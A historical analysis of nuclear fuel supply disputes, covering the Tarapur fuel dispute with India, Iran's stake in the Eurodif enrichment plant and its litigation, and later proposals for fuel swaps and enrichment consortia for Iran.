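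India did not reprocess the American fuel either. The Indian commentary in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010) complained that the fuel had been piling up at the station for nearly forty years. The 1980s did not properly test Christopher's fear that a cutoff would lead to either step, because France took over the supply. But in late 1993 India had no supplier and no agreement, and it still took neither step.

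The most likely reason is that India needed to buy more fuel, and any seller would insist on safeguards. In August 1994 India asked the IAEA to extend the new agreement to fuel for Tarapur from China, which the agency's record of the amendment calls "another State".

### Plutonium fuel, China and Russia

India could make an alternative at home, mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), in which plutonium replaces some of the U-235. Reactors like Tarapur can burn it. In August 1982 a minister told the lower house of parliament that India had already spent a substantial sum on MOX and would continue (Lok Sabha, *Oral Answers*, 1982). By 1993, engineers had tested some bundles in the CIRUS research reactor and planned to use MOX at Tarapur on a large scale from 1995, when Kanavi expected the uranium to run low. But operators would have had to reload MOX every nine months instead of every eighteen, which would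 have cut output further. India loaded a few MOX assemblies at Tarapur in the 1990s but never ran the station on MOX.

China delivered enriched uranium to India in 1995. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but not the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had made full-scope safeguards a condition of sale in 1992, so the sale broke none of the group's rules.

Russia was a member, and its sale caused more trouble. In 2000 it agreed to supply 58 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and it delivered the fuel early the next year. At Kanavi's rate of ten tonnes per reactor every eighteen months, that would last a little over four years. Moscow relied on an exception for supplies essential to a plant's safe operation. Thirty-two of the group's 34 members rejected the argument. Their objection was reasonable, because an operator who runs short of fuel can shut a reactor down safely.

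By early 2006 India needed more fuel, and Russia agreed to supply another 60 tonnes on the same grounds. In July 2005 the United States had promised India that it would consider fuel for Tarapur "expeditiously" and encourage its partners to do the same. But the State Department objected that the Russian sale should wait until India had carried out its side of that bargain.

### What India asked for in 2006

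President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, reached a bargain in July 2005. Bush promised to seek changes in American law and in the suppliers' rules so that India could buy nuclear goods without full-scope safeguards. Tarapur was a small part of the deal. India's mines could no longer supply enough natural uranium for its own heavy-water reactors, so many were running well below capacity.

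In March 2006 India published a plan to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards by 2014. The plan also recorded a set of American fuel assurances. Negotiators copied them almost word for word into Article 5.6 of the cooperation agreement whose text the two governments settled in July 2007. Under the article, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *U.S.-India Agreement for Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2007), the United States was prepared to:

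- write the fuel assurances into the cooperation agreement itself and put it before Congress;
- join India in negotiating a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA;
- support an Indian "strategic reserve" of fuel against any disruption over the lifetime of the reactors;
- convene, if supply stopped all the same, a group of friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore it.

These clauses seem to address what had gone wrong at Tarapur. The 1963 agreement had limited India's fuel stock to about one load and tied India to one seller. The new text allowed India to keep a fuel reserve for decades and mentioned firms in several nations. It also included a group of friendly suppliers, which made a formal procedure of the kind of help France had improvised in 1982.

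In return, India accepted permanent safeguards on its civilian plants, a condition it had refused to both Washington and Paris in 1982. It kept one qualification, a right to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. The article does not define these measures, and the same sentence provides for safeguards against withdrawing material from civilian use "at any time", so the right is hard to read as permission to expel inspectors.

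### A legal duty or a political promise?

In 1982 Rao had argued that a 1978 American law could not affect a 1963 agreement. The new agreement weakened that argument, because Article 2 requires each government to carry out the agreement in accordance with its own laws and licence requirements.

One of those laws was the Hyde Act of December 2006, which let the president waive several provisions of the Atomic Energy Act for India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The act also included policy statements that conflicted with the assurances in Article 5.6. Under these statements, any fuel reserve should match reasonable operating needs, and if American exports to India stopped, Washington should try to stop other countries from supplying it too. The United States also kept the right to suspend fuel supply or all civil nuclear cooperation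 unilaterally, which the Indian commentary of 2010 likened to what had happened to Tarapur.

When Bush sent the agreement to Congress in September 2008, he described the fuel assurances as political commitments that the agreement did not make legally binding. Pranab Mukherjee, the Indian external affairs minister who signed the agreement on 10 October, described the assurances as part of it and as the basis of the whole initiative (Indian Embassy, 2008).

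The wording supports Bush's reading. Article 5.6 names no quantity, price or delivery date, and its verbs are "is willing to", "will support" and "is prepared to". The 1963 agreement made a stronger promise, binding the United States to sell Tarapur all the fuel it needed, and that promise failed. The 2007 agreement gave India a weaker promise but better protection against a breach.

### What the cutoff changed

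India's unsafeguarded plants and its 1974 test came before the cutoff, so the cutoff cannot explain them. India had also already sought foreign partners. *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, a history of Franco-Indian nuclear ties, traces them back to the early 1950s and records that India turned down a French offer when it made the Tarapur agreement. The 1998 weapon tests are hard to attribute to a fuel dispute that France had settled sixteen years earlier.

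After the cutoff, India preferred to find another seller rather than enrich its own reactor fuel. Kanavi wrote in 1993, fifteen years after the American law, that India had no large-scale enrichment plant.

The cutoff's effect shows most clearly in the terms India asked for. A buyer with no history of interrupted supply would have had little reason to insist on a lifetime reserve and a rescue procedure. The wider range of suppliers is weaker evidence, since India was short of uranium and would have bought it abroad anyway once the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it in September 2008. The French company AREVA soon sold it 300 tonnes of uranium. According to Business Standard, the list of suppliers the Indian government gave in 2016 included Russia, Canada and Kazakhstan but not the United States.

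### Tarapur in 2026

Russia has fuelled Tarapur since 2001. In a parliamentary answer of December 2011, collected by the Indian research institute IDSA, the government said that Tarapur's two old reactors and two Russian-built ones at Kudankulam needed 318 tonnes of low-enriched uranium over five years. It also cited a long-term contract with Russia.

Both old reactors, each rated at 160 megawatts, went offline in 2020 for refurbishment, not for lack of fuel. Engineers replaced the coolant recirculation pipes and added a filtered venting system. The regulator let unit 1 restart in December 2025 and on 7 May 2026 cleared unit 2 for another ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *World's oldest operating nuclear units back on India's grid* (2026). IANS's *Primary coolant pump test facility inaugurated at Tarapur atomic power station* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Ajit Kumar Mohanty,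 the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, called the extension a sign of "technological self-reliance". That is a fair description of the engineering work, but the reactors still depend on enriched uranium from abroad.

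## Eurodif: Iran's share, its cancellation and the French refusal

Unlike India, which had kept its agreement when the American fuel stopped, Iran cancelled its Eurodif purchases in the summer of 1979, a year and a half before the first delivery was due. Short accounts often leave out this order of events. Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, correctly write that Iran invested over $1 billion and never received its share of the uranium.

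### A shared plant under French law

President Georges Pompidou proposed a European enrichment plant at a summit in The Hague in 1969. The aim, according to Genton's 1980 report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, was a supply that did not depend solely on the Americans and the Russians. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the first studies, then left to build centrifuges together as Urenco. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif at the end of 1973. Sweden soon withdrew because its government changed its policy on nuclear investment, and Iran took over Sweden's 10 per cent share.

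Genton regretted that a planned European enterprise had shrunk to an ordinary French company with foreign shareholders. The shareholders had seats on a supervisory board, which appointed the managers and had a Belgian chair in 1980. Each partner had the right and the duty to buy a part of the output in proportion to its shares.

The partners argued hard over the site. Italy offered better tax terms, and France won only because its Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which owned the process, fully backed Tricastin in the Rhône valley. Genton acknowledged that French firms received three-quarters of the orders and that the secret of the diffusion barriers was easier to protect at home. A French site also spared France's own reactors the political risk of relying on a plant abroad. The foreign partners took on that risk.

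In March 1980 France, Belgium and Spain signed a convention on Eurodif, but it dealt mainly with taxes and non-proliferation controls. Iran had not joined it.

### How Iran came to own a tenth

France and Iran signed a nuclear cooperation accord on 27 June 1974. The Paris Court of Appeal (1986) later listed the contracts that state bodies and companies from the two countries made under the accord. The last column of the table shows in which contracts the parties agreed to settle disputes under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a business body that organises private arbitration.

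| Date | Parties | Content | Place of arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 1975 | CEA and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran | Founds Sofidif, 60 per cent French and 40 per cent Iranian, with rights to uranium in the same proportion | None named |
| 23 February 1975 | Iranian government and CEA | Iran lends $1 billion | Geneva |
| 13 November 1975 | Eurodif and Sofidif | Eurodif reserves 25 per cent of its output for Sofidif | Geneva |
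| 13 November 1975 | Sofidif and its two shareholders | Divides Sofidif's uranium between them | Paris |
| 7 July 1977 | Iranian government and Eurodif | Iran lends 943 million francs | Geneva |
| 26 April 1978 | The Sofidif partners | Each side transfers its rights to another state body | No clause |

Iran held its 10 per cent stake in Eurodif only indirectly, through its 40 per cent share of Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. France owned the other 60 per cent of Sofidif, which together with its direct holding gave it 51.5 per cent of Eurodif in 1980.

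The Belgian Senate's *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de Overeenkomst met betrekking tot EURODIF* (1980), the bill by which Belgium approved the convention, puts the plant's full capacity at 10.8 million SWU a year. That meant about 2,840 tonnes of uranium at 3 per cent U-235, enough for a hundred large reactors. Iran's tenth came to 284 tonnes, enough for ten reactors, when it was building four.

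Iran also held 20 per cent of Coredif, a company formed to study a second plant of the same type, according to a 1977 American report quoted in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Eurodif held 51 per cent of Coredif, so Iran's combined direct and indirect interest in the second plant was about a quarter.

Iran signed the contract for the $1 billion loan on 23 February 1975, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Newspapers and later articles usually misdate the loan to 1974, the year of the accord. Some also treat it as the purchase price of the uranium, but Iran's right to uranium came from its shares in Sofidif.

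Arms Control Today describes the $180 million that Iran paid in 1977 as a payment for future enrichment. The court's list contains no such payment, but it does include a loan of 943 million francs to Eurodif, worth about $190 million at the time. The two are very probably the same money. If so, Iran had made two loans rather than paying in advance for fuel. Together the loans were worth about a third of the plant's cost of 15.5 billion francs, and Iran was entitled to repayment of both whether or not it ever took any uranium.

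### Iran withdraws

The new government in Tehran had no use for ten reactors' worth of fuel. Builders abandoned the two half-finished German reactors at Bushehr early in 1979. In April, Iran cancelled two French reactors at Darkhovin, where construction had only just begun, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. Their components stayed in France and went into a power station at Gravelines.

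*Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, gives the fullest account of how Iran left Eurodif. Early in 1979 Iran stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it would need, and stopped paying its advances as a shareholder and its bills as a customer. In June it gave notice that it was abandoning its nuclear programme and would acquire no more enriched uranium. A telex of 23 July confirmed that the contracts had ended.

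Eurodif was already producing by then, and had made its first delivery, to the French electricity company EDF, on 9 April 1979. But no delivery to Iran was due yet. Customers of an enrichment plant normally supply their own natural uranium, and Genton records that Iran's first consignment was due at Tricastin in June 1980. Iran was to receive its first enriched uranium in January 1981.

The Belgian government told its parliament in December 1980 that the Iranian shareholder meant to honour its financial obligations to the company and asked only to be released from its purchases. But Genton had written two months earlier that Iran had also stopped paying as a shareholder and had made contradictory statements about keeping its stake.

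The request was not unreasonable in itself. Italy's nuclear programme was also running late, and it could not use all its uranium. In 1980 it negotiated its stake down from 25 to 16.25 per cent, and Cogema, the CEA's fuel company, took over the difference. But Italy gave up the shares along with the purchases, whereas Iran stopped paying, announced its decision instead of negotiating, and seems to have hoped to keep a profitable share in a plant whose product it would not buy.

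### Was there a refusal in 1981?

Some accounts, including Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant*, say that Iran asked for its uranium in 1981 and that France refused. Wikipedia attributes the claim to *La République atomique*, a 2001 work by David Carr-Brown and Dominique Lorentz that links the Eurodif dispute to terrorist attacks on France in the 1980s. No document from the time supports the claim, and several count against it.

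In December 1980, a few weeks before the first delivery was due, Iran was still asking to be released from its purchases. In January 1981 the parties signed the terms of reference for an arbitration in which the French companies sought damages because Iran would not take the uranium. An Iranian demand for delivery would have been a strong defence, and a French refusal would have nearly defeated the claim. But Iran's lawyers argued only that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction, and none of the later French judgments mentions such a demand.

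Iran's political demands did not include uranium either. When an Iranian deputy prime minister visited Paris in May 1986, he asked for the loan money, action against Iranian exiles in France and an end to French support for Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran works to repair ties with Soviets and French*.

Someone may have raised the matter informally in 1981, and no record could rule that out. More likely, a writer took the date of the first scheduled delivery, knew that Iran had received nothing, and assumed that France had refused.

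### Freezing the loan

Eurodif and Sofidif went to arbitration and to the commercial court in Paris. They wanted security for their claim, and the obvious asset was the money the CEA owed Iran. In October 1979 they obtained a conservatory attachment, an order that freezes a debtor's property until the dispute is decided. The court provisionally set the amount at nine billion francs, about twice the value of the original loan.

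Eurodif estimated its loss from Iran's default at more than nine billion francs from 1981 to 1990. Iran's tenth of the output would have been about 10.8 million SWU over that decade, so the claim comes to roughly 830 francs per SWU. That looks like the full price of the enrichment, not just the profit. A plant that sells less also uses less electricity, and Eurodif's own studies, cited in the Belgian bill, showed that the plant could run well below capacity without becoming unprofitable. The true loss was probably much smaller, but no tribunal ever calculated it.

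The litigation over the freeze lasted ten years. The central issue was state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not normally seize another country's property.

- On 21 April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal lifted the freeze. It accepted that a state loses its immunity over assets used for a purely commercial activity, and nobody denied that the loan had helped to build the plant. But once repaid, the court reasoned, the money would be ordinary public funds with no particular purpose, and so immune.
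- On 14 March 1984 the Court of Cassation overturned that decision. The debt came from the very funds that Iran had committed to the nuclear programme, it said, so judges had to look at the nature of that programme first. It sent the case to the appeal court at Versailles.
- On 9 July 1986 the Versailles court found that the activity was commercial and that the companies' claim arose from it. The freeze stood.
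- On 20 March 1989 the Court of Cassation dismissed Iran's last appeals. Judges could establish the purpose of the loan from other agreements, even if the loan contract did not state it, and freezing money did not interfere with the arbitration.

Those rulings decided only whether the money could stay frozen. They did not decide whether Iran had broken its contracts or what it owed.

The CEA controlled Cogema, which held the majority in both Eurodif and Sofidif, so two companies under the CEA's control had obtained an order stopping the CEA from repaying its own creditor, Iran. The companies did have a claim and the legal reasoning is respectable, but a lender in Iran's position would not have felt that it was dealing with independent parties.

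### An arbitration without a result

The arbitrators ruled on the merits once, on 25 April 1985, when they held that Iran's agencies had failed to perform their obligations and that Sofidif deserved compensation. They ordered an expert assessment of the damage but did not appoint an expert.

Iran challenged the award, and on 19 December 1986 the Paris Court of Appeal set it aside. The terms of reference had required the arbitrators to settle their jurisdiction before anything else, and they confirmed this in their first order, in February 1981. A year later they reversed that order and decided to rule on jurisdiction and the merits together. Iran's agencies had not argued the merits, because they denied that the arbitrators had any authority over the dispute.

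The many contracts made this worse. The arbitrators treated Sofidif's founding agreement and the protocol on dividing its uranium as a single whole, with arbitration in Paris. They apparently never examined the supply contract between Eurodif and Sofidif, which named Geneva, and they did not deal with the separate clauses in the loans. The court said that without one framework contract, they had to establish their authority contract by contract. The judges did not say that Iran was in the right, but the one decision that found it liable to Sofidif was set aside.

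### Repayment, and the hostages

By 1986 pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon were holding eight French hostages and had named repayment of the loan among their demands. France did not deny the debt, but it counterclaimed $14 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986). Of this, $9 billion was for uranium that Iran had refused and $5 billion was for the cancelled French reactors. The newspaper almost certainly printed francs as dollars, since the uranium figure matches Eurodif's claim.

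In July 1986, the month the Versailles court upheld the freeze, the two governments reached a tentative agreement on a first instalment of $330 million. They initialled a revised text on 29 October. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported on 23 November that Iran's official news agency had confirmed the deposit. Nephew and Clawson say that France did not pay until 1991, which is wrong for this instalment and the next.

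Iran's parliament agreed in May 1987 to send the rest of the loan dispute to international arbitration, according to *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987) in MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern oil and finance. That December, soon after kidnappers in Lebanon freed two French hostages, France announced a second payment of $330 million. In the same week it expelled a group of Iranian dissidents to Gabon. Officials insisted that repaying a debt was not the same as paying a ransom, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *French play price-is-right guessing game over hostages with Iran*. France did owe the money, but the timing suggests that it scheduled the payment around the hostages' release.

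By September 1989 France had repaid $630 million, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989), and the two sides agreed to meet every month. They also had to settle their dispute over the reactors. In February 1991 arbitrators told the French builder, Framatome, to pay Iran 550 million francs for unfulfilled obligations and interest. That October another tribunal ordered Iran to pay Framatome and two other firms 4.06 billion francs, or $716 million, for the power station it had cancelled, according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991).

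A general settlement followed at the end of 1991. Arms Control Today puts Iran's total reimbursement at $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. If that includes the earlier instalments, as the word "total" suggests, slightly under $1 billion remained to be paid. The $600 million in interest works out to about 4 per cent a year, which was below inflation for much of the period, although Iran may have collected some interest before the dispute began. The French firms also received compensation, partly through an export insurance company, so Iran may not have borne the whole cost of its cancellation.

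### The murder of Georges Besse

Georges Besse ran Eurodif from 1974 to 1976, while it was building the plant. He later headed Cogema, the metals company Péchiney and, from 1985, the carmaker Renault. On 17 November 1986, about five days before France paid the first instalment, gunwomen from the far-left group Action Directe shot him dead outside his home in Paris.

Nobody disputes that Action Directe killed Besse, and French courts convicted members of the group, but Iran's involvement is disputed. Lorentz, relying partly on the writer Roland Jacquard, argues that Action Directe had ties to a Lebanese armed faction and that both were acting for the Islamic Republic. Wikipedia's article attributes this claim to French anti-terrorist intelligence, but notes that others find it odd for a Marxist group to kill on behalf of a clerical government. A regional newspaper, *Le Dauphiné libéré*, described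 Besse as hostile to negotiations with Iran, which would supply a motive.

Nephew and Clawson go furthest, writing that the killers acknowledged acting at Iran's behest, but they give no source for the confession. They also write that France decided one week after Besse's murder to repay Iran. The money arrived within that week, but the two governments had initialled the accord nineteen days before the murder and had agreed on the sum in July.

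Action Directe had its own reasons for choosing a man like Besse. It had murdered the armaments engineer René Audran in January 1985 and tried to kill Guy Brana, a vice-president of the French employers' federation, in April 1986. Alexandre Moatti, writing in *Un ingénieur d'exception* (2011), an issue of the French engineering journal Annales des Mines devoted to Besse, sees a campaign against a "technostructure" of elite engineers. But he complains that nobody has fully explained the precise causes of the murder. The Iranian link therefore remains an allegation. The hostage-takers' demand for the loan is much better documented, and it is enough to show that the money dispute had become dangerous.

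### Iran asks for uranium after all

Iran's interest in nuclear power returned during the 1980s. According to Wikipedia, Reza Amrollahi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, visited the Eurodif plant in December 1986 and proposed renewed cooperation, but signed nothing.

Uranium came up again in May 1988, when the last three French hostages in Lebanon were freed. Deseret News' *Release of French captives came with strings attached* reported that France had agreed, among other things, to allow "unrestricted" exports of Eurodif uranium to Tehran. If France did promise that, it broke the promise, and Iran would have a stronger grievance than any based on the 1975 contracts. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from unnamed sources in a report that also gave the loan as twice its actual size.

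Iran made its firmer demand around the time of the 1991 settlement, when it asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France answered that the contract had expired in 1990.

The evidence supports 1990 as the end date for Iran's purchases. Eurodif had calculated its damages for 1981 to 1990, which only makes sense if the purchases were to end then, and Belgium had chosen the size of its stake to cover its reactors until 1990. France was also in the middle of a settlement that compensated French firms for the orders Iran had cancelled, and a seller that has received damages for a lost sale does not normally have to make the sale as well.

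Iran could argue that it was still entitled to uranium, because Sofidif's founding agreement tied each partner's right to uranium to its shareholding, and Iran still held its shares. No court seems to have ruled on whether that right outlived the supply contract. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later stated that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, which would mean that Iran gave up its claim in the settlement. Wikipedia's article says that the settlement restored Iran's right to 10 per cent of the output, but the Arms Control Today article it cites says only that Iran remained an indirect shareholder and that France would not deliver. Part of the settlement is still secret, so the ministry's version is the best available, though it comes from one of the parties.

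The contract's expiry freed France from its obligation to deliver, but it does not explain why France refused to sell. Eurodif sold enrichment to foreign customers, and a new contract would have been simple to write. Iran was already under Western sanctions, and its officials have long blamed the refusal on American pressure, which may well be right. Iran also had no working power reactor in 1991, because Iraqi air strikes had damaged the unfinished ones at Bushehr, and a country that asks for reactor fuel without a reactor invites suspicion.

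### What each side owed

Iran was obliged to buy from Eurodif for ten years, until 1990, to supply the natural uranium for those purchases, and to pay its advances as a shareholder. It defaulted on all three obligations for reasons that made sense to a government that had just given up nuclear power, but no supplier had failed it. France never denied that it owed Iran the loan, but with the help of French courts it withheld repayment for years as security for a claim whose size nobody had established.

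For the first decade after 1979, Iran refused to take the uranium, and France sued it for refusing. It is unclear whether France would have sent enriched uranium to Khomeini's government in January 1981, because Iran never tested this. The claim that "France refused to deliver after 1979" is right only about the later period, when Iran wanted the fuel again and France turned it down after the contract had run out.

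By 1991 France could reasonably say that it had no promise left to keep, whereas the American promise at Tarapur still had years to run. Iran has a stronger complaint about the money, though in later nuclear negotiations it talked mostly about the uranium. It had lent about $1.2 billion to a friendly government's nuclear industry, and a change of regime was enough to tie up the principal for seven to twelve years.

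### Dividends without uranium

In 2007 Iran's atomic energy organisation still held 40 per cent of Sofidif, which still held 25 per cent of Eurodif. By then Sofidif only sat on Eurodif's supervisory board, collected the dividend from its stake and passed it on to its two shareholders. A reporter at the French ministry's briefing that April mentioned a sum of 17 to 18 million euros for 2006.

In December 2006 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation. A French decree of 8 February 2007 required the economy minister's permission for any payment to the organisation, and the ministry said that France was not giving permission. Iran's dividend therefore stopped, and although it owned a tenth of the enrichment plant, it could get neither uranium nor income from it.

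The plant, which France had renamed after Georges Besse in 1988, ran until 7 June 2012. Its diffusion process had become too expensive compared with centrifuges, and demand had fallen after the Fukushima accident. Enerzine, a French energy news site, reported an agreement under which the owners ran the plant at its technical minimum in its last phase, freeing about 1,000 megawatts of electricity for EDF. Engineers expect dismantling to take about 30 years and produce 300,000 tonnes of waste.

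## Iran after Eurodif: Russian fuel, home enrichment and consortium offers

Eurodif became part of a much larger dispute after August 2002, when an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had worked on enrichment, uranium conversion and plutonium separation for up to 18 years without declaring it, according to *The IAEA and Iran* (2018), by the London research group BASIC. Iranian officials have cited their dealings with Western suppliers to explain both why Iran wanted to enrich uranium and why it had hidden the work.

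### What Iranian officials have said

M. Javad Zarif, then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, wrote in an article for the New York Times on 18 November 2005 that nuclear material Iran had bought and owned was "illegally withheld" and that Iran could not exercise its rights as a shareholder in multinational nuclear companies (Zarif 2005, *An Unnecessary Crisis*). He did not name Eurodif, but it is the obvious case. He argued that relying on foreign fuel alone would leave reactors worth billions "hostage to the political whims of suppliers". He also blamed these denials for Iran's secrecy, which he called discretion about lawful work.

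Zarif left out Iran's own role, including its cancellation of the Eurodif purchases in 1979. He also complained that others had broken contracts to build reactors in Iran. That complaint is fair for the German builder of Bushehr, but Iran itself cancelled the two French reactors at Darkhovin.

In 2006 Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported a claim by Iranian officials that Eurodif was holding 50 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride belonging to Iran. An American diplomatic cable of October 2009, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), gives the same figure from Western press reports citing sources in Tehran. If Iran did own this material, it is a stronger grievance than the purchase contract, since ownership does not lapse when a contract does. But the quantity is small, as 50 tonnes of hexafluoride contains about 34 tonnes of uranium. If that was natural uranium, it would make about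 three tonnes of reactor fuel at 5 per cent, or less than two months' supply for one large reactor.

According to Nephew and Clawson, Iranian officials were still citing Eurodif in 2025 as proof that Iran could never again rely exclusively on foreign suppliers. Some Western writers tell the story much as Tehran does. A 2025 commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, describes the Europeans as reneging after the revolution and does not mention that Iran had cancelled.

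### Russia's offer to enrich for Iran

Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 while it negotiated with France, Germany and Britain. In August 2005 the three governments offered a package under which Iran would give up making its own fuel, and Iran rejected it. Russia then proposed a compromise under which Iran would keep some steps of fuel production at home but renounce enrichment, and instead own part of a joint venture that enriched uranium in Russia.

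Washington could accept Russian fuel because it objected to the technology. "Our concern is Iran's ability to reprocess and enrich," Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, said when President Vladimir Putin visited the White House in September 2005, according to a declassified record reported by Iran International. But for Iran, the plan closely resembled Eurodif, because it would again own a share in a plant that another government controlled and have no access to the machines. Arms Control Today suggested at the time that Iran's experience with Eurodif might explain its reluctance.

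Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, told Meier on 23 January 2006 that the Russian idea was worth discussing but that Iran did not want to lose enrichment at home (*Interview with Ambassador Ali Asghar Soltanieh*). He cited a past "lack of assurance of supply" and the absence of any legally binding guarantee, and said Iran wanted "some sort of safety factor" in case deliveries stopped.

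By his own figures, that safety factor would have been small. The full plant at Natanz was to have more than 50,000 centrifuges and make 30 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year. Iran planned 20 power reactors, which would need about 400 tonnes a year at Holdren's figure of 20 tonnes each. Natanz could have fuelled one or two of them, and Iran would still have depended on foreign fuel for the others. The plant makes more sense as a reserve for a single reactor such as Bushehr, but only if Iran could also make fuel assemblies to fit a Russian design.

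Iran had restarted centrifuge research that month, and Soltanieh called the decision irreversible. He also warned that Iran would begin industrial enrichment if the IAEA's board sent its case to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran to the council in early February. Russian and Iranian officials still met in Moscow on 20 February, as RFE/RL (2006) reported, but they never reached an agreement. Russia meant the joint venture to replace enrichment in Iran, but Iran would accept it only as an addition.

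In June 2006 the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany made a fuller offer, which the council later attached to Resolution 1747. The offer included a partnership in the Russian plant and a reserve of up to five years' fuel for Iran under IAEA supervision. The governments insisted that Iran first suspend enrichment, and Iran refused.

The same year, Mohammad Saidi, the deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, counter-proposed that France form an enrichment consortium with Iran. He said France could "realistically control enrichment activities" through Eurodif and its parent company Areva. France would be an odd choice of partner for a government that regarded Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers were unreliable, unless Iran mainly cared about having the plant on its own territory.

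### The fuel swap of 2009

The research reactor in Tehran, which the United States supplied in 1967, makes medical isotopes. It had run on Argentine fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent since 1993, and by late 2009 it had enough left for about another year. On 2 June 2009 Iran asked the IAEA for help in buying more. Perkovich and Goldschmidt (2009) pointed out in *Establishing the Right Precedent in Supplying Fuel to Iran* that Iran needed the fuel and that the Security Council's sanctions allowed it to import such fuel.

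France, Russia and the United States attached the condition that Iran send about 1,200 kilograms of its own low-enriched uranium to Russia for further enrichment, after which France would make the fuel. That was about three-quarters of Iran's stock, and Iran would have needed a year to replace it at its production rate then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Response to LEU Fuel Deal Unclear*. During that year Iran would have had too little for a bomb. France wanted all 1,200 kilograms out of Iran by the end of 2009 and would not take part for less, according to a French position paper quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009).

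Iran agreed in principle on 1 October but objected to France's involvement when negotiators met in Vienna to settle the details. Foreign minister Manouchehr Mottaki said there was "no need for France to be present", and Soltanieh told Iranian television that he had raised Eurodif in the talks because of a "previous unfortunate confidence deficit". The Hindu reported Areva's view that Iran was only a "sleeping partner" in the plant. France and Argentina were the only countries able to make this fuel, and Argentina wanted to arrest Iran's new defence minister over a 1994 bombing in Buenos Aires, so Iran had almost no chance of getting the fuel without France.

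The plan also met opposition inside Iran. Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament, distrusted the offer and suspected a secret deal to take the uranium away under the pretext of supplying fuel. Mir Hossein Mousavi, who had lost that year's disputed presidential election, objected instead that the plan would ruin "the hard work of thousands of scientists".

On 17 November Mottaki announced that Iran would not send its nuclear fuel abroad and would consider only a simultaneous exchange on its own soil. He told an Iranian news agency that Iran did not trust Russia and France to follow through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear fuel won’t go abroad, a top Iranian says*. He also objected to giving 1,200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent for 116 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent, in a statement published by Iran Watch as *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs Manouchehr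 Mottaki* (2009).

His objection to the quantities has some merit. The 1,200 kilograms of uranium Iran was to send contained about 42 kilograms of U-235, and the fuel it would get back contained about 23. Roughly 800 kilograms would have been enough if Russia had enriched it until the leftover uranium was only as rich in U-235 as natural uranium. The other governments had chosen the larger amount to reduce Iran's stockpile, not because the reactor fuel required it.

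A buyer that had once paid and received nothing would also ask for a simultaneous exchange. The trouble was that Iran would have held the whole stock, and kept adding to it, until the fuel was ready.

In early 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent. That May it agreed with Brazil and Turkey to store 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium in Turkey. By then its stockpile had grown, and Washington and its partners rejected the arrangement and obtained new sanctions. By October American officials wanted Iran to send out 2,000 kilograms, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Fuel Negotiations*. Iran later learned to make the reactor's fuel too. Here a failed supply deal did push Iran to enrich to a higher level, though it already had the centrifuges.

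### A regional consortium

The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium at home to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep a stock of at most 300 kilograms. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran later dropped the limits and enriched to 60 per cent. In the 2025 negotiations, Iran could cite the US withdrawal as a more recent broken promise than Eurodif.

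On 31 May 2025 Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, gave Iran a written proposal for a consortium of regional countries, possibly including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. It would supply reactor fuel to its members under IAEA monitoring. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* listed these interim terms:

- Iran would temporarily lower its enrichment to 3 per cent.
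- Its underground plants would stop operating for an agreed period.
- Plants above ground could enrich only to the level that reactors need.

The American plan also included help with new power reactors. Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025) reported in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* that Iran would have to stop all enrichment at home once it began to receive any of the plan's benefits.

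The proposal did not specify a site for the plant. Washington said it could not be in Iran, and a senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium based elsewhere was "certainly doomed to fail". Omani and Saudi officials had discussed an island in the Persian Gulf, which might have let each side claim victory. Iranian negotiators planned to suggest Kish or Qeshm, both Iranian islands. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said on 2 June that Iran would join a consortium but that the consortium could "in no way replace enrichment on Iranian soil", according to Iran International's *Consortium cannot replace enrichment inside Iran, says Tehran* (2025).

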